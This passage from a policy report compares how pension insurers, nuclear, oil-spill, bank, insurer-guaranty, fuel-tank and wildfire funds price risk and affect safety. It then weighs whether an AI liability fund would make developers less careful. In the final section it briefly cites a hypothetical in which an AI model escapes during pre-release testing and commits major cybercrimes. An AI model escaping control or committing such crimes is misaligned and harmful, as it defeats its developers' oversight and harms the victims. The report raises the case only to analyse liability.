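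Much of the gap arises because pension plans tend to fail in recessions. Imagine two insurance contracts that each pay $100 about one year in ten, one if a particular factory burns down and the other if there is a recession. Each costs the insurer $10 a year on average. An insurer that sells thousands of contracts on different factories can charge slightly more than $10 for each. But recession contracts all pay out together, just when the insurer's own investments have lost value and it is hard to raise money, so the insurer might reasonably want $20 for each.

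Kiska and colleagues found a difference of about this size. They estimated that PBGC would lose $32.4 billion more than it collected over ten years, not counting any charge for the risk that many losses would come at once. A private insurer would have wanted $63.4 billion on top of the existing premiums to take on the same losses.

These estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. When Kiska and colleagues assumed that the value of companies' assets was 20% less volatile, their $63.4 billion estimate fell to $32.9 billion. When they assumed it was 20% more volatile, the estimate rose to $98.6 billion.

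Kiska and colleagues expected about $39 billion of claims from 2006 to 2013, but PBGC's totals imply that it took on only about $24 billion in the 20 years from 2006 to 2025. That doesn't show the estimate was wrong, because it averaged very different outcomes. They gave a better than 40% chance that claims through 2014 would be $15 billion or less, and a 10% chance that claims would exceed $120 billion. An average that includes a small chance of very large losses will usually look too high afterwards, much as hurricane insurance looks overpriced after ten calm years. Congress also tightened the funding rules in 2006, which should have reduced the losses.

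Bad rules also caused some of the high price, since they let companies underfund their plans and keep most of the plans' money in shares. Brown reports that Boyce and Ippolito calculated that with stricter limits on both, and premiums adjusted for risk, the average premium could have been lower than what companies were already paying.

### Should weak companies pay more?

The simplest argument for tying premiums to a company's finances is that a uniform premium is unfair, because stronger companies subsidise weaker ones, some of which are their competitors. Historically, 28.3% of companies rated below investment grade defaulted within ten years, compared with 2.7% of those rated higher. Kiska and colleagues calculated that the weaker group's premiums would have to be 18.5 times higher to bring PBGC's net cost per dollar of benefits down to the stronger group's level.

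Some people support this subsidy because they see PBGC as a form of social insurance, in which prosperous companies help pay for the pensions of workers in declining industries such as steel. Feldman and Phaup reply that prosperous companies won't keep doing this indefinitely, because they can close their plans and stop paying.

The other argument for risk-based premiums is deterrence, but they would probably do little to deter companies from taking risks that could make them fail. A company deciding whether to borrow $2 billion to buy a rival is unlikely to change its mind over a few million dollars in pension premiums, and Kiska and colleagues expect little effect on such decisions.

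A premium tied to the plan's investments might work better, because a company can sell shares and buy bonds much more easily than it can change its business. Kiska and colleagues estimated that cutting the average plan's holdings of shares from 70% to 30% would reduce PBGC's ten-year cost by $9.9 billion. Raising the flat premium from $19 to $30, as the government proposed at the time, would have reduced it by only $1.8 billion. A company close to bankruptcy may still prefer to gamble, so Kiska and colleagues note that a direct limit on shares might be more effective than a higher premium.

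A harder problem is that by the time a company looks likely to fail, it may not be able to afford a fair premium. The weak company in the example would owe $10 million a year when it was probably struggling to pay its suppliers. Any money it paid PBGC would also not reduce the shortfall in its pension plan.

Life insurers avoid this by selling long policies to people while they are healthy and keeping the price fixed if they get ill. PBGC could similarly charge healthy companies a little extra for the chance that they will decline later. That would bring in the money on time, but it wouldn't deter companies from becoming riskier, because their premiums wouldn't rise if they did. It is hard to design a premium that does both.

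Critics of risk-based premiums raise three other problems:

- **They could push weak companies into bankruptcy.** PBGC would then have to take over the plans it was trying to protect itself from. Brown accepts that market premiums might do this to some companies, but doubts that it makes sense to keep a company alive with underpriced pension insurance.
- **They would rise in recessions.** Suppose a company's plan is $100 million short and the company has a 1% chance of failing, so a premium equal to the expected loss is $1 million. If a recession doubles the shortfall and triples the chance of failure, the premium rises to $6 million just as the company runs short of cash. The existing charge for underfunding has a milder version of this problem, since it would only double.
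- **A government agency would have to judge the finances of thousands of private companies.** About 60% of the single-employer plans PBGC insured in 2010 had fewer than 100 members, and many of their sponsors don't publish accounts. Topoleski adds that the usual measures don't work equally well across industries. Airlines, for example, normally carry more debt than most companies, so a level of debt that would be alarming at a software company might be ordinary for an airline.

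Deposit insurance charges riskier banks more, but Topoleski suggests that banks are easier to assess because they mostly hold financial assets with standard measures of risk.

Political pressure might also distort the ratings. The airlines won their own exemption from the 2006 funding rules and would presumably have lobbied PBGC about their ratings too.

### Who should set the price?

PBGC cannot change its own premiums. Feldman and Phaup pointed out in 1993 that Congress acted so slowly that by the time it raised premiums to cover current losses, PBGC could usually already foresee larger ones. One of their options was to let PBGC set premiums according to risk. Congress could still help a struggling industry by paying part of its premiums from the federal budget, where taxpayers could see the cost.

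In 2005, the George W. Bush administration proposed risk-based premiums for financially troubled companies, but Congress left them out of the 2006 reform. In its budget for 2008, the administration proposed letting PBGC's board set the charge for underfunding, but nobody introduced a bill to do it.

The Obama administration's 2011 proposal went further. It would have replaced the charge for underfunding with one based on the pension plan's finances, the sponsor's finances and the likely loss to PBGC. It would have barred PBGC from relying on credit agencies' ratings, required it to keep increases small when the economy was weak, and capped each company's premium at four times what it paid in 2010. In its next budget, the administration proposed that PBGC's board begin setting premiums in 2014, after a year of study and public comment, and estimated that this would save $16 billion over ten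 years.

In its budget resolutions for 2012 and 2013, the House accepted that PBGC needed reform to prevent a taxpayer bailout, but it did not adopt the plan. Two bipartisan groups made smaller suggestions. The Simpson–Bowles commission wanted PBGC's board to have the power to raise both existing premiums. A task force led by Pete Domenici and Alice Rivlin wanted pension plans that held more of their money in shares to pay higher premiums.

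Congress kept control and raised the existing charges instead. This was much simpler than rating every company, and it raised a lot of money. Weak companies may even pay more than they would have under the Obama plan. If the weak company in the example has 10,000 members, its 2010 premium would have been $1.25 million, so the Obama plan would have capped its premium at $5 million a year. In 2026 it pays $6.3 million. But the safe company also pays $6.3 million, though its expected cost is only $0.1 million.

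### Charging safe companies too much

The 2026 rates are almost six times the 2005 rates, close to the 6.5 times that Kiska and colleagues estimated a private insurer would want. Inflation accounts for some of the increase, but the risk has fallen sharply since 2005. In *Academy Highlights Potential Benefits of Congress Revising Currently Mandated PBGC Single-Employer Premium* (January 2026), the American Academy of Actuaries called the surplus "far out of proportion" to the risk.

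The Academy compared PBGC's surplus for the previous year, $54.2 billion, with the total underfunding of all insured single-employer plans in 2024, $85 billion. The surplus would therefore have covered almost two thirds of the shortfall if every underfunded plan had failed at once. The Academy expects the surplus to pass $100 billion within ten years at current rates and says that high premiums are a major reason employers give up their plans.

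Bruce Cadenhead, who made the Academy's case, is also chief actuary at Mercer, which advises employers on pensions, according to CIO's *Investment Gains Fuel Fifth Straight Year of Asset Growth*. But the numbers support his case. The main reason for caution about cutting premiums is that underfunding can grow quickly. Plans that must report large shortfalls to PBGC were $7 billion short in 2000 and $354 billion short in 2004. If Congress cut premiums now and share prices then collapsed, it would have to raise them again during a recession.

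Congress has slowed the increases a little. CIO's *PBGC Unveils 2026 Premiums With Modest Adjustments* reports that a 2022 law froze the charge for underfunding at $52. The flat premium and the cap still rise with wages. The freeze doesn't help fully funded plans, which pay only the flat premium.

An employer with a healthy plan can save money without leaving PBGC altogether, by buying annuities for some members and keeping the plan going for the rest. A company that moves 1,000 retirees to an insurer saves $111,000 a year in flat premiums. Employers are especially tempted to move people with small pensions. For someone owed $100 a month, the $111 premium adds about 9% to the $1,200 the employer pays in benefits each year.

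By September 2026, an insurer would take on a company's pensions for close to the value shown in the company's accounts, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Strong defined benefit funding opens a window for pension risk transfer*. After the transfer, state guaranty associations cover the retirees instead of PBGC.

The number of people in the single-employer programme fell 45%, from 33.4 million in 2011 to 18.4 million in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. In the previous nine years, when premiums were much lower, it fell by about 2%. The number of plans fell by 13% from 2011 to 2025, so the average plan shrank by more than a third. This would be consistent with companies moving groups of members out to save on a charge per person. Premiums probably don't explain the whole drop, because many employers had already closed their plans to new workers, and rising interest rates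 made annuities cheaper after 2021.

In 1996 the economist Zvi Bodie described how this could end in disaster. A fall in share prices would leave many plans underfunded, and several large ones would fail. Congress would raise premiums, healthy companies would buy annuities and leave, and taxpayers would pay for the bankrupt plans that remained. Brown wrote in 2007 that much of this had already happened.

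Premiums rose and healthy companies left, but PBGC ended up with a surplus instead of a bailout, partly because no second wave of large failures came. If one had, PBGC would have had far fewer companies to charge for the losses.

### Britain's levy on the risk of failure

Britain tried an approach that Congress would not adopt. Its Pension Protection Fund sets its own levy within limits fixed by law. In its first year, the fund charged plans according to their size. After that, it had to raise at least 80% of the money through a levy based on risk. This levy depended on the plan's shortfall and on the employer's chance of becoming insolvent within a year, using scores the fund bought from a commercial credit-scoring company. The fund later also considered how risky the plan's investments were.

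A levy exactly proportional to risk would charge the weak company in the example 100 times as much as the safe one. The real difference was smaller because the fund grouped employers into bands and capped the levy for the riskiest plans. But the fund did show that a public body could score thousands of private companies every year, including small ones. Whether that was possible was one of the main doubts about risk-based levies in the United States.

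The levy may be one reason Guan and Lui found less gambling with pension money in Britain. But the Pensions Regulator got its powers over parent companies and former owners at almost the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the levy contributed.

The Pension Protection Fund has since stopped charging most plans. In October 2026 it announced that it would collect no levy from conventional plans for 2027/28 (Pension Protection Fund, *PPF will not impose a levy on schemes for 2027/28*). This will be the third year in a row without one (Professional Pensions, *PPF confirms zero levy for 2027/28 and one-year pause to ACS levy*, 2026). The fund also paused for one year a separate levy on "alternative covenant" schemes, which rely on something other than an ordinary employer for support.

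Stopping the levy has avoided the American problem of charging companies for a surplus the fund doesn't need. This used to be risky because British law limited increases in the levy to 25% a year, so a levy of zero could not be raised. The government moved to change that rule in 2025 so that the fund could start charging again if it had to.

But the levy can't discourage risk while nobody pays it. A nearly insolvent company with a badly underfunded plan now pays the same as a safe company with a fully funded one, as in the United States before 1988. Any deterrence has to come from the funding rules and the regulator, at least until the fund needs money again.

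## What have funds for nuclear accidents, oil spills, failed banks and wildfires shown?

Pension debts build up over decades, but an AI disaster would more likely be a single accident that left one company owing more than it could pay. Several industries that face such accidents have their own funds, as do banks and insurers, which can fail within days. Most of these funds have paid the people they exist to protect. It is harder to tell whether they made companies more or less careful, because governments usually tightened safety rules around the same time.

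### Nuclear power

When American companies began planning nuclear power plants in the 1950s, insurers offered them only about $60 million of liability cover, far less than a severe accident could cost. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government promised up to $500 million on top of the private insurance. Congress later replaced that promise with a charge on the industry.

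The act now provides three layers. First, each plant site must have $500 million of private cover, which its operator buys from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. Second, if an accident costs more than that, every reactor operator in the country pays a retrospective assessment of up to about $158 million per reactor, plus as much as 5% for legal costs, in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million. With around 95 reactors, the first two layers total about $16 billion. Third, if damage exceeds that total, the operators owe nothing more, and Congress has promised only to decide at the time how to compensate the remaining victims, which might mean charging the industry again.

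If a nuclear accident did $8 billion of damage, insurers would pay $500 million and reactor operators would pay the remaining $7.5 billion, about $79 million per reactor over four years. The operator that caused the accident would pay the same amount per reactor as the others, so a company with one reactor would pay only about 1% of the $7.5 billion. This would create a serious moral hazard if the company did not also face the loss of a reactor worth billions and the cost of cleaning up the site. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the cleanup cost about $1 billion and the plant's owner came close to bankruptcy.

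Three Mile Island is also the largest test of the insurance. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, which was less than the first layer at the time, so operators have never had to pay an assessment. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the Japanese government estimated in 2016 that compensation alone would cost about ¥8 trillion, or roughly $70 billion, more than four times the American total. The second layer, which CSIS wants Congress to copy for AI, is therefore untested and could be much too small for a worse accident.

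According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, American Nuclear Insurers regularly sends specialised engineers to inspect plants and shares their reports and recommendations with the operators. Ordinary insurers often hesitate to spend money on safety advice, since a competitor can copy it or win over customers who find it annoying. American Nuclear Insurers has no competitor in nuclear liability insurance, so it doesn't have this problem.

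The operators also inspect each other. Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after Three Mile Island. When managers at one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took those warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

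American plants have had far fewer serious safety problems since the 1980s, and people who have studied the institute think it deserves much of the credit. But this is an impression based mostly on case studies such as Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1996). The federal regulator also became stricter in those years, and operators wanted to avoid shutdowns because they are very expensive. Nobody has been able to compare American reactors with similar ones that lacked the insurance.

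Critics call the cap on liability a subsidy, because operators pay nothing to insure against damage above $16 billion. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) valued the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year under the 1988 version of the act. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected their method and got about $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. A large reactor produces around 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the subsidy is worth about a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour on the highest estimate and less than a hundredth of a cent on the lowest. The estimates differ so much because no American accident has come near the cap, so economists have to guess how likely one is.

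*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* argues that the cap on nuclear operators' liability adds little moral hazard, because bankruptcy limits what a company can pay anyway. A cap well above what the company is worth, combined with compulsory insurance, would get victims more money than unlimited liability would. The paper also suggests that liability far above about $200 billion would lead companies to do less of the risky activity, without making them more careful. This is a good defence of a high cap, but the nuclear cap is less than a tenth of $200 billion. The largest American operator, Constellation, is worth tens of billions of dollars, so the cap could protect it from damages it could afford to pay.

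### Oil spills

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund gets most of its money from a flat tax on oil, which was 9 cents a barrel in 2025 (about a fifth of a cent per gallon). Refineries pay it on the crude oil they receive, and importers pay it on petroleum products. The tax is the same whether the oil arrives on a well-kept tanker or a rusty one, and the company paying it may not own the ship.

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for cleanup and damage when the spiller is unknown or can't or won't pay, or when costs exceed the spiller's legal limit. In 2004 the tanker Athos I hit an abandoned anchor in the Delaware River and spilled about 264,000 gallons of oil. The cleanup cost $133 million, but the law limited the owner's share to about $45 million, so the fund paid the other $88 million. The government then sued Citgo, which had chartered the ship to deliver oil to its refinery, and won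 in the Supreme Court in 2020.

The largest test of the oil spill fund was the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010. The fund held about $1.6 billion and could spend at most $1 billion on one spill, while the disaster cost BP about $65 billion. Federal law capped BP's liability for economic damage at $75 million unless it had been grossly negligent, but BP waived the cap under heavy political pressure. The fund mainly advanced money for the government's response, and the government billed BP. If a small company had drilled the well, victims would have had to rely on a fund worth less than 3% of the final bill.

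Tanker spills in American waters fell sharply after 1990, when Congress overhauled the law and gave the fund its present role. The new law also raised shipowners' liability, required emergency plans and began phasing out single-hulled tankers, and any of these would do more to prevent spills than the fund's flat tax. It is reasonable to think the law as a whole reduced spills, but there is no evidence that the fund itself made anybody more careful.

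### Banks

Bank deposit insurance has the most developed system for charging members according to risk. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank and pays when regulators close the bank. It charged every bank the same rate until 1993. It now uses examiners' confidential ratings and measures of financial strength to set yearly rates from 2.5 to 42 cents per $100 of a bank's assets minus its capital. A bank with $10 billion in assets after subtracting capital could pay from $2.5 million to $42 million a year.

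This system hardly operated from 1996 to 2006, because Congress barred the FDIC from charging well-rated banks while the fund was above its target, so more than 90% of banks paid nothing. Then 489 banks failed from 2008 to 2013, at a cost of about $73 billion. By the end of 2009 the fund was $20.9 billion in deficit, and the FDIC made banks pay three years of premiums in advance, which brought in about $45 billion. The prepayment worked because thousands of banks were still in business. By late 2025 the fund held about $150 billion.

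In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed within three days of each other. Most of their deposits were above the insurance limit, but the government protected all of them to prevent runs on other banks. The law required the FDIC to recover the cost, which it estimated at $16.3 billion, from the industry. The FDIC charged about 114 banks a special assessment on their uninsured deposits above the first $5 billion, and JPMorgan Chase set aside $2.9 billion for it. Basing the charge on uninsured deposits was fairer than charging all banks equally, because those deposits had made the two failures so dangerous. However, the charge came too late to influence the two banks that failed, and people with large deposits may now expect the government to protect them again.

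The risk ratings had not given much warning either. GAO reported that examiners had rated both banks broadly satisfactory in the years before they failed. If examiners misjudge a bank's risk, a premium based on their judgement will be wrong too.

In the early twentieth century, several American states insured deposits at state-chartered banks, but nationally chartered banks nearby had no insurance. Calomiris and Jaremski (2019), in *Stealing Deposits*, found that the insured banks attracted deposits from their rivals and took more risk with them. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002), in *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?*, compared 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that banking crises were more likely in those with explicit deposit insurance, especially where regulation was weak. There is no equally clear measurement of how much risk-based insurance rates in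 the United States have reduced this risk-taking.

### Insurers that pay for failed rivals

The state guaranty associations on which Friedman modelled shared liability often pay up to $300,000 per claim. Most keep no large reserve, so after an insurer fails they charge the surviving insurers in proportion to the premiums they collect in the state, usually up to 1% or 2% of those premiums a year. If insurers in a state collect $10 billion a year, a 2% charge raises $200 million a year, so a $1 billion shortfall would take five years to cover.

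The largest property and casualty failure was Reliance, which collapsed in 2001 and cost the associations more than $2 billion. The system coped, partly because many states and hundreds of insurers shared the bill. Florida had a harder time after several home insurers failed in 2022 and 2023. Its association added a 1% emergency charge to policies from October 2023, so the customers of surviving insurers paid. Many other states let insurers recover assessments through higher prices or lower state taxes, which gives them less reason to care whether a rival is reckless.

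Lee, Mayers and Smith (1997) found in *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking* that after a state set up a guaranty association, shareholder-owned insurers moved into riskier investments, while mutuals did not. Their test relied on states having set up these associations at different times. The result counts against the idea that insurers that might have to pay for one another will watch one another closely enough to prevent moral hazard.

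Moral hazard does seem to depend on who ultimately pays, though. *The Role of Monitoring in Reducing the Moral Hazard Problem Associated with Government Guarantees* (Brewer, Mondschean and Strahan, 1997) found that life insurers held riskier investments in states where taxpayers bore the cost of failures than in states where other insurers did. An insurer can't inspect a competitor's books, but it can press the state regulator to do so, and it has more reason to if it will have to pay for the competitor's failure.

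### Underground fuel tanks

The clearest evidence comes from petrol stations. In the late 1980s the federal government began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for a leak, typically up to $1 million. Many small stations couldn't afford insurance, so most states set up public funds to pay for cleanups. These funds usually got their money from a fuel tax or a flat yearly fee per tank, so the owner of a 30-year-old steel tank paid the same as the owner of a new one with double walls.

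Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) found in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that private insurance reduced leaks from gas stations' fuel tanks. They explain that other ways of preventing leaks often disappoint because fines don't deter a small station that would simply go bankrupt, and inspectors can't visit every station often enough to enforce safety rules. Checking that a station has insurance is much easier, and the insurer then has its own reasons to check the tank.

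Most of the available numbers come from a related study by Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*. Michigan's fund ran out of money in 1995 and tank owners had to buy private insurance, while neighbouring states kept their funds. Using 14 years of records from individual stations, the study found that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%. This prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years, saving more than $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental damage, or about $130,000 per leak. Private insurers charged more for tanks that were likely to leak, so owners closed or replaced them sooner.

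Owners might also have reported fewer leaks once a report could raise their premiums, but they have to test the soil when they close a tank, so it is hard to hide a leak forever. Tank insurance is a good example of what Trout calls a net regulatory effect, in which an insurer's checks and prices prevent more harm than its cover encourages. The effect may not carry over easily to other industries, because an insurer can learn most of what it needs to know about a tank from its age and construction, and with hundreds of thousands of tanks in the country it soon finds out whether its prices are right.

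### California's wildfire fund

California's wildfire fund is the newest of these schemes, and a single accident may have used it up. Under a doctrine called inverse condemnation, the state's courts make utilities pay for property damage from fires their equipment starts, even if the utilities weren't negligent. No other state applies this rule to privately owned utilities, according to the California Earthquake Authority's *Enhancing California’s Resiliency to Natural Catastrophes* (2026). After the fires of 2017 and 2018, the largest utility, PG&E, filed for bankruptcy, and lenders worried about the state's other two big utilities, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric.

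In July 2019 the state set up a fund of about $21 billion, half from the three companies' shareholders and half from their customers. Customers pay their half through a charge on electricity bills that runs until the end of 2035 and raises about $902 million a year, or about $78 for each of 11.5 million customers. A formula that includes some measures of risk set each company's share in 2019, but the shares are fixed, so a company that becomes safer doesn't pay less. The planners hoped the money would last 10 to 15 years while the utilities made their equipment safer.

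A utility must itself pay the first $1 billion of claims in a year. The fund pays the rest, and the state's utilities commission later decides whether the company acted prudently. If not, the company must repay the fund. Legal Planet's *California Wonders if it is Doing Wildfire Risk All Wrong* (2025) describes a little-known cap on that repayment, which depends on the value of the company's grid and is about $4 billion for Edison.

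Edison's shareholders have less at stake under these rules than they seem to. Edison's financial filings show that its customers pay for the self-insurance that covers the first $1 billion, except for at most $12.5 million that shareholders pay. If a fire cost $15 billion and the commission found that Edison had been imprudent, the company would repay about $4 billion, and the fund would still lose about $10 billion.

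The wildfire fund's safety conditions are stricter than those of most of the other schemes. To get the full benefit of the fund, a utility needs a yearly safety certificate, which requires a plan to prevent fires, oversight by its board and executive pay that depends on safety. The utilities have spent tens of billions of dollars on prevention since 2019. But the state renewed Edison's certificate in December 2024, less than a month before the worst fire the fund has faced.

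The Eaton fire, which broke out near Pasadena on January 7, 2025, killed 19 people and destroyed or damaged more than 9,000 buildings. In August 2026 the county fire department concluded that electrical arcing on an out-of-service transmission tower had caused the fire, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Must Face Jury Over Equipment's Role in Massive 2025 Fire* (2026). The line had been idle since 1971. Lawyers for the victims say a power surge on a nearby line briefly re-energised the idle line.

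Before the Eaton fire, the fund had covered only two PG&E fires, which had cost it $1.13 billion by June 2026, according to the California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), which oversees it. Estimates of insured losses from the Eaton fire range from $7 billion to $22.8 billion. The fund held $14.4 billion in March 2026 and could borrow more against future charges on customers. Insurers that have paid homeowners can claim the money back from Edison, and the first two to settle reportedly accepted an average of 55 cents on the dollar. If all insurers settled at that rate, and insured losses matched a widely reported estimate of $15.2 billion, their claims would cost about $8.4 billion. Uninsured losses, deaths and injuries would add to that, so the council can't yet tell whether the money will run out.

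The fund has still been useful to victims. PG&E's 2019 bankruptcy froze fire victims' claims, but Edison stayed solvent and started a voluntary compensation programme within ten months of the Eaton fire. By July 2026 it had offered more than $743 million to about 5,200 claimants and paid more than $314 million, as Insurance Journal's *California Utility Has Offered $750M in Program for Eaton Fire Victims* (2026) reports. Edison still faces around 2,000 lawsuits from 38,000 plaintiffs, according to DiGangi's *Lack of wildfire reform is having ‘dire and escalating impacts’: SCE* (2026), and the first trial is due in late January 2027.

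The state closed the original account to fires that started after September 19, 2025, and authorised a new one of up to $18 billion. Customers would pay half between 2036 and 2045, and the utilities' shareholders would pay the other half, mostly in yearly instalments from 2029. The new account held no money in mid-2026, and it will lapse if the California Earthquake Authority, which runs the fund, doesn't activate it by the end of 2028. The Authority estimated that the account would need $36 billion, twice the authorised maximum, to have a 75% chance of lasting 20 years.

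Lawmakers tried and failed to agree on a longer-term solution in 2026. Austin (2026), in *California lawmakers stall Newsom's wildfire liability bill*, reports that legislators thought Governor Gavin Newsom's plan did too little for victims. LAist's *Wildfire liability bill dies without a vote on final day of session* (2026) describes a measure that Newsom and the utilities opposed, so the two reports may refer to different versions. PG&E then postponed about $2 billion of investment, according to Vacar and Rasmus (2026), in *PGE to defer $2B in capital investments after wildfire reforms collapse*. Edison's chief executive warned that waiting until 2027 would be costly, though both companies stand to gain from lower liability.

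PG&E may not have to repay anything for its two fires. On November 13, 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission published a proposed decision that would let the company recover its costs (*New Filings*, 2026). If the commissioners adopt it, the first test of the repayment rule will probably end without a penalty.

It is too early to measure the fund's effect on safety. The utilities did more to prevent fires after 2019, but the state ordered much of that work and customers paid for most of it. Large fires are also rare and depend heavily on the wind, so we can learn little about how careful a company has been from a few quiet years or one disaster.

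### The designs and their outcomes

In the table, "measured" means researchers compared firms or places with and without the scheme, or before and after the scheme changed. "Impression" means safety changed, or experts think it did, but nobody has separated the fund's effect from other causes.

| Fund | How members pay | Largest test | What happened to safety | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Insurance premiums, then an equal charge per reactor after an accident | Three Mile Island, about $71 million, which didn't reach the second layer | Serious problems became rarer, and inspections probably helped | Impression |
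| Oil spills | Flat tax per barrel | Deepwater Horizon, which BP mostly paid for | Tanker spills fell after 1990, when ship rules also changed | Impression |
| Bank deposits | Premiums that rise with risk, plus special assessments | Failures from 2008 to 2013, about $73 billion, which put the fund in deficit | Insured banks took more risk, and risk-based rates may have limited this | Measured for the insurance, impression for the rates |
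| Failed insurers | Charge on survivors after a failure, in proportion to premiums | Reliance, more than $2 billion | Insurers owned by shareholders made riskier investments | Measured |
| Fuel tanks | Fuel tax or flat fee per tank | Michigan's fund, which ran out of money in 1995 | Leaks fell by more than 20% when private insurance replaced the fund | Measured |
| California wildfires | Fixed shares from shareholders, and a charge on customers | The Eaton fire, which may use up the original fund | Utilities spent much more on prevention, mostly under state orders | Impression |

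## Would a fund make AI developers less careful than they are without one?

Shareholder-owned insurers took more risk after states set up guaranty associations, and petrol stations had fewer leaks after Michigan closed its fund for tank leaks. An AI fund could likewise make developers less careful. But AI developers already don't face the full cost of a disaster, because a company can lose only what it owns. The fund's effect should therefore be measured against how careful developers are today, not how careful they would be if they paid for all the harm they caused.

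### What a precaution is worth to the developer

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a model that could cause a $200 billion loss. More security testing would cut the chance of that loss from 2% to 1%. The testing is worth $2 billion to society (1% of $200 billion) but only $0.5 billion to the developer, which can lose at most $50 billion. If the testing costs $1.2 billion, a developer that thinks only about money will skip it.

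Adding a guaranty fund with an exhaustion threshold doesn't make the developer less careful. The developer still loses its whole $50 billion before the fund pays anything, so the testing is still worth $0.5 billion to it. The victims get $200 billion instead of $50 billion, provided the rivals can pay. Friedman similarly argues that ordinary liability law already creates moral hazard and that victims bear the cost. A fund would move that cost to the rest of the industry.

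A flat-rate fund that pays from the first dollar is much worse. The developer loses nothing in an accident and pays the same contribution whether or not it tests, so it gains nothing from testing. Michigan's tank fund had a similar weakness because it charged 7/8 of a cent on every gallon of fuel, according to the state's Underground Storage Tank System Cleanup Advisory Board (2013).

| Arrangement | Most the developer can lose | Value of the testing to the developer | What victims receive |
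|---|---|---|---|
| No fund | $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $50 billion |
| Fund that pays once the developer runs out of money | $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $200 billion |
| Fund that pays everything above $20 billion | $20 billion | $0.2 billion | $200 billion |
| Flat-rate fund that pays from the first dollar | Nothing | Nothing | $200 billion |

The last row assumes that the developer's contributions don't rise after the accident. If five developers had to refill the fund in equal shares, each would pay $40 billion, and the testing would be worth $0.4 billion to the developer that caused the loss. So a flat-rate fund weakens the incentive to be careful much less with five members than with thousands, although the careless developer would still pay no more than the most careful one.

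The third row is like the lower triggers that Friedman considers. To restore the incentive to be careful, Friedman would turn the payout into a loan and deny government grants and legal protections to a company that triggers the fund. A loan could work well if the developer survives and earns enough to repay it. If it doesn't, its rivals still bear the loss, only earlier.

No version of the fund gives a developer a reason to reduce damage if it would go bankrupt anyway. Suppose better shutdown procedures would cut the loss from an accident from $200 billion to $100 billion without making the accident less likely. At a 2% risk, that saves society $2 billion on average, but the developer goes bankrupt either way and saves nothing. With an exhaustion threshold, the $2 billion saving would go to its rivals. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* concludes that ordinary damages can't regulate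 risks this large and suggests punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation.

### Customers might stop checking

Lee, Mayers and Smith found that state guaranty associations changed how insurers behave. By the reasoning above, they shouldn't have, because they already have an exhaustion threshold and pay only after an insurer fails. One likely reason is that customers became less careful, since a guaranty lets them buy the cheapest policy without asking whether the insurer will still exist when they make a claim. NBER's *State Guaranty Funds Encourage Insurers to Take Excessive Risks* adds that companies at or near insolvency may be especially prone to moral hazard. An exhaustion threshold does little to restrain these companies because they have little left to lose.

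The same could happen with AI. Without a fund, a hospital choosing between two suppliers of diagnostic software might prefer the richer one, which could pay if something went wrong. If a fund would pay either way, the hospital might choose the cheaper one. A developer could also advertise its cover as evidence of safety. The policy memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* raises this problem about insurance in general.

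People who lose power because an attacker used an AI model against the grid never chose the model's developer, so compensating them wouldn't remove any check on the developer. A fund limited to bystanders would therefore do less damage to incentives than one that also paid business customers.

### How much do developers respond to money?

The example assumes that a developer's care depends on what it could lose, but Trout doubts that this is the main influence. Trout considered a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that. Several start-ups probably couldn't when Trout was writing in 2025, but the leading ones have since become much more valuable. Trout had previously treated developers' inability to pay large damages as the industry's main problem and was surprised to conclude that other pressures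 matter more.

The race for market share is one pressure that can make AI developers less careful even without a fund. A start-up that is burning through its investors' money will probably worry more about falling behind next year than about a disaster that may never happen. Safety research also helps competitors who didn't pay for it, and founders tend to be overconfident. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

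If Trout is right, a fund is unlikely to make the largest developers much more reckless, because fear of paying damages isn't what restrains them. But charging them for the fund wouldn't make them much safer either, unless somebody also inspected them or set rules.

### Would rivals police one another?

A fund gives the developer's rivals a reason to care about the developer's safety. If four rivals split the $150 billion shortfall equally, each would owe $37.5 billion, so the testing in the example is worth $375 million to each of them and $1.5 billion to all four. Adding the developer's own gain of $0.5 billion brings the industry's total to $2 billion, which equals the gain to society.

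Friedman expects this to make developers monitor one another and share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in models. Friedman thinks any remaining moral hazard might even help, since a company that expects its rivals to be reckless has more reason to watch them. Each company would prefer that another did the monitoring, but four companies with $375 million at stake can probably agree to share the cost.

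Rivals can spot dangers in a company's public model more easily than dangers inside the company. Anyone can test a public model, and Trout notes that this is quite cheap. But in one of Trout's examples of an AI catastrophe, a model escapes during testing, before its release, and commits several major cybercrimes. Rivals couldn't test that model or check the security around it.

Developers would also have good reason to refuse inspection by rivals, because an inspector would need to see unreleased models and security weaknesses. Nuclear operators found inspections easier to accept, partly because most of them sold electricity in separate areas. AI developers would probably need an independent inspector they all trusted. Trout thinks their existing industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, has a very long way to go before it resembles the nuclear industry's institute.

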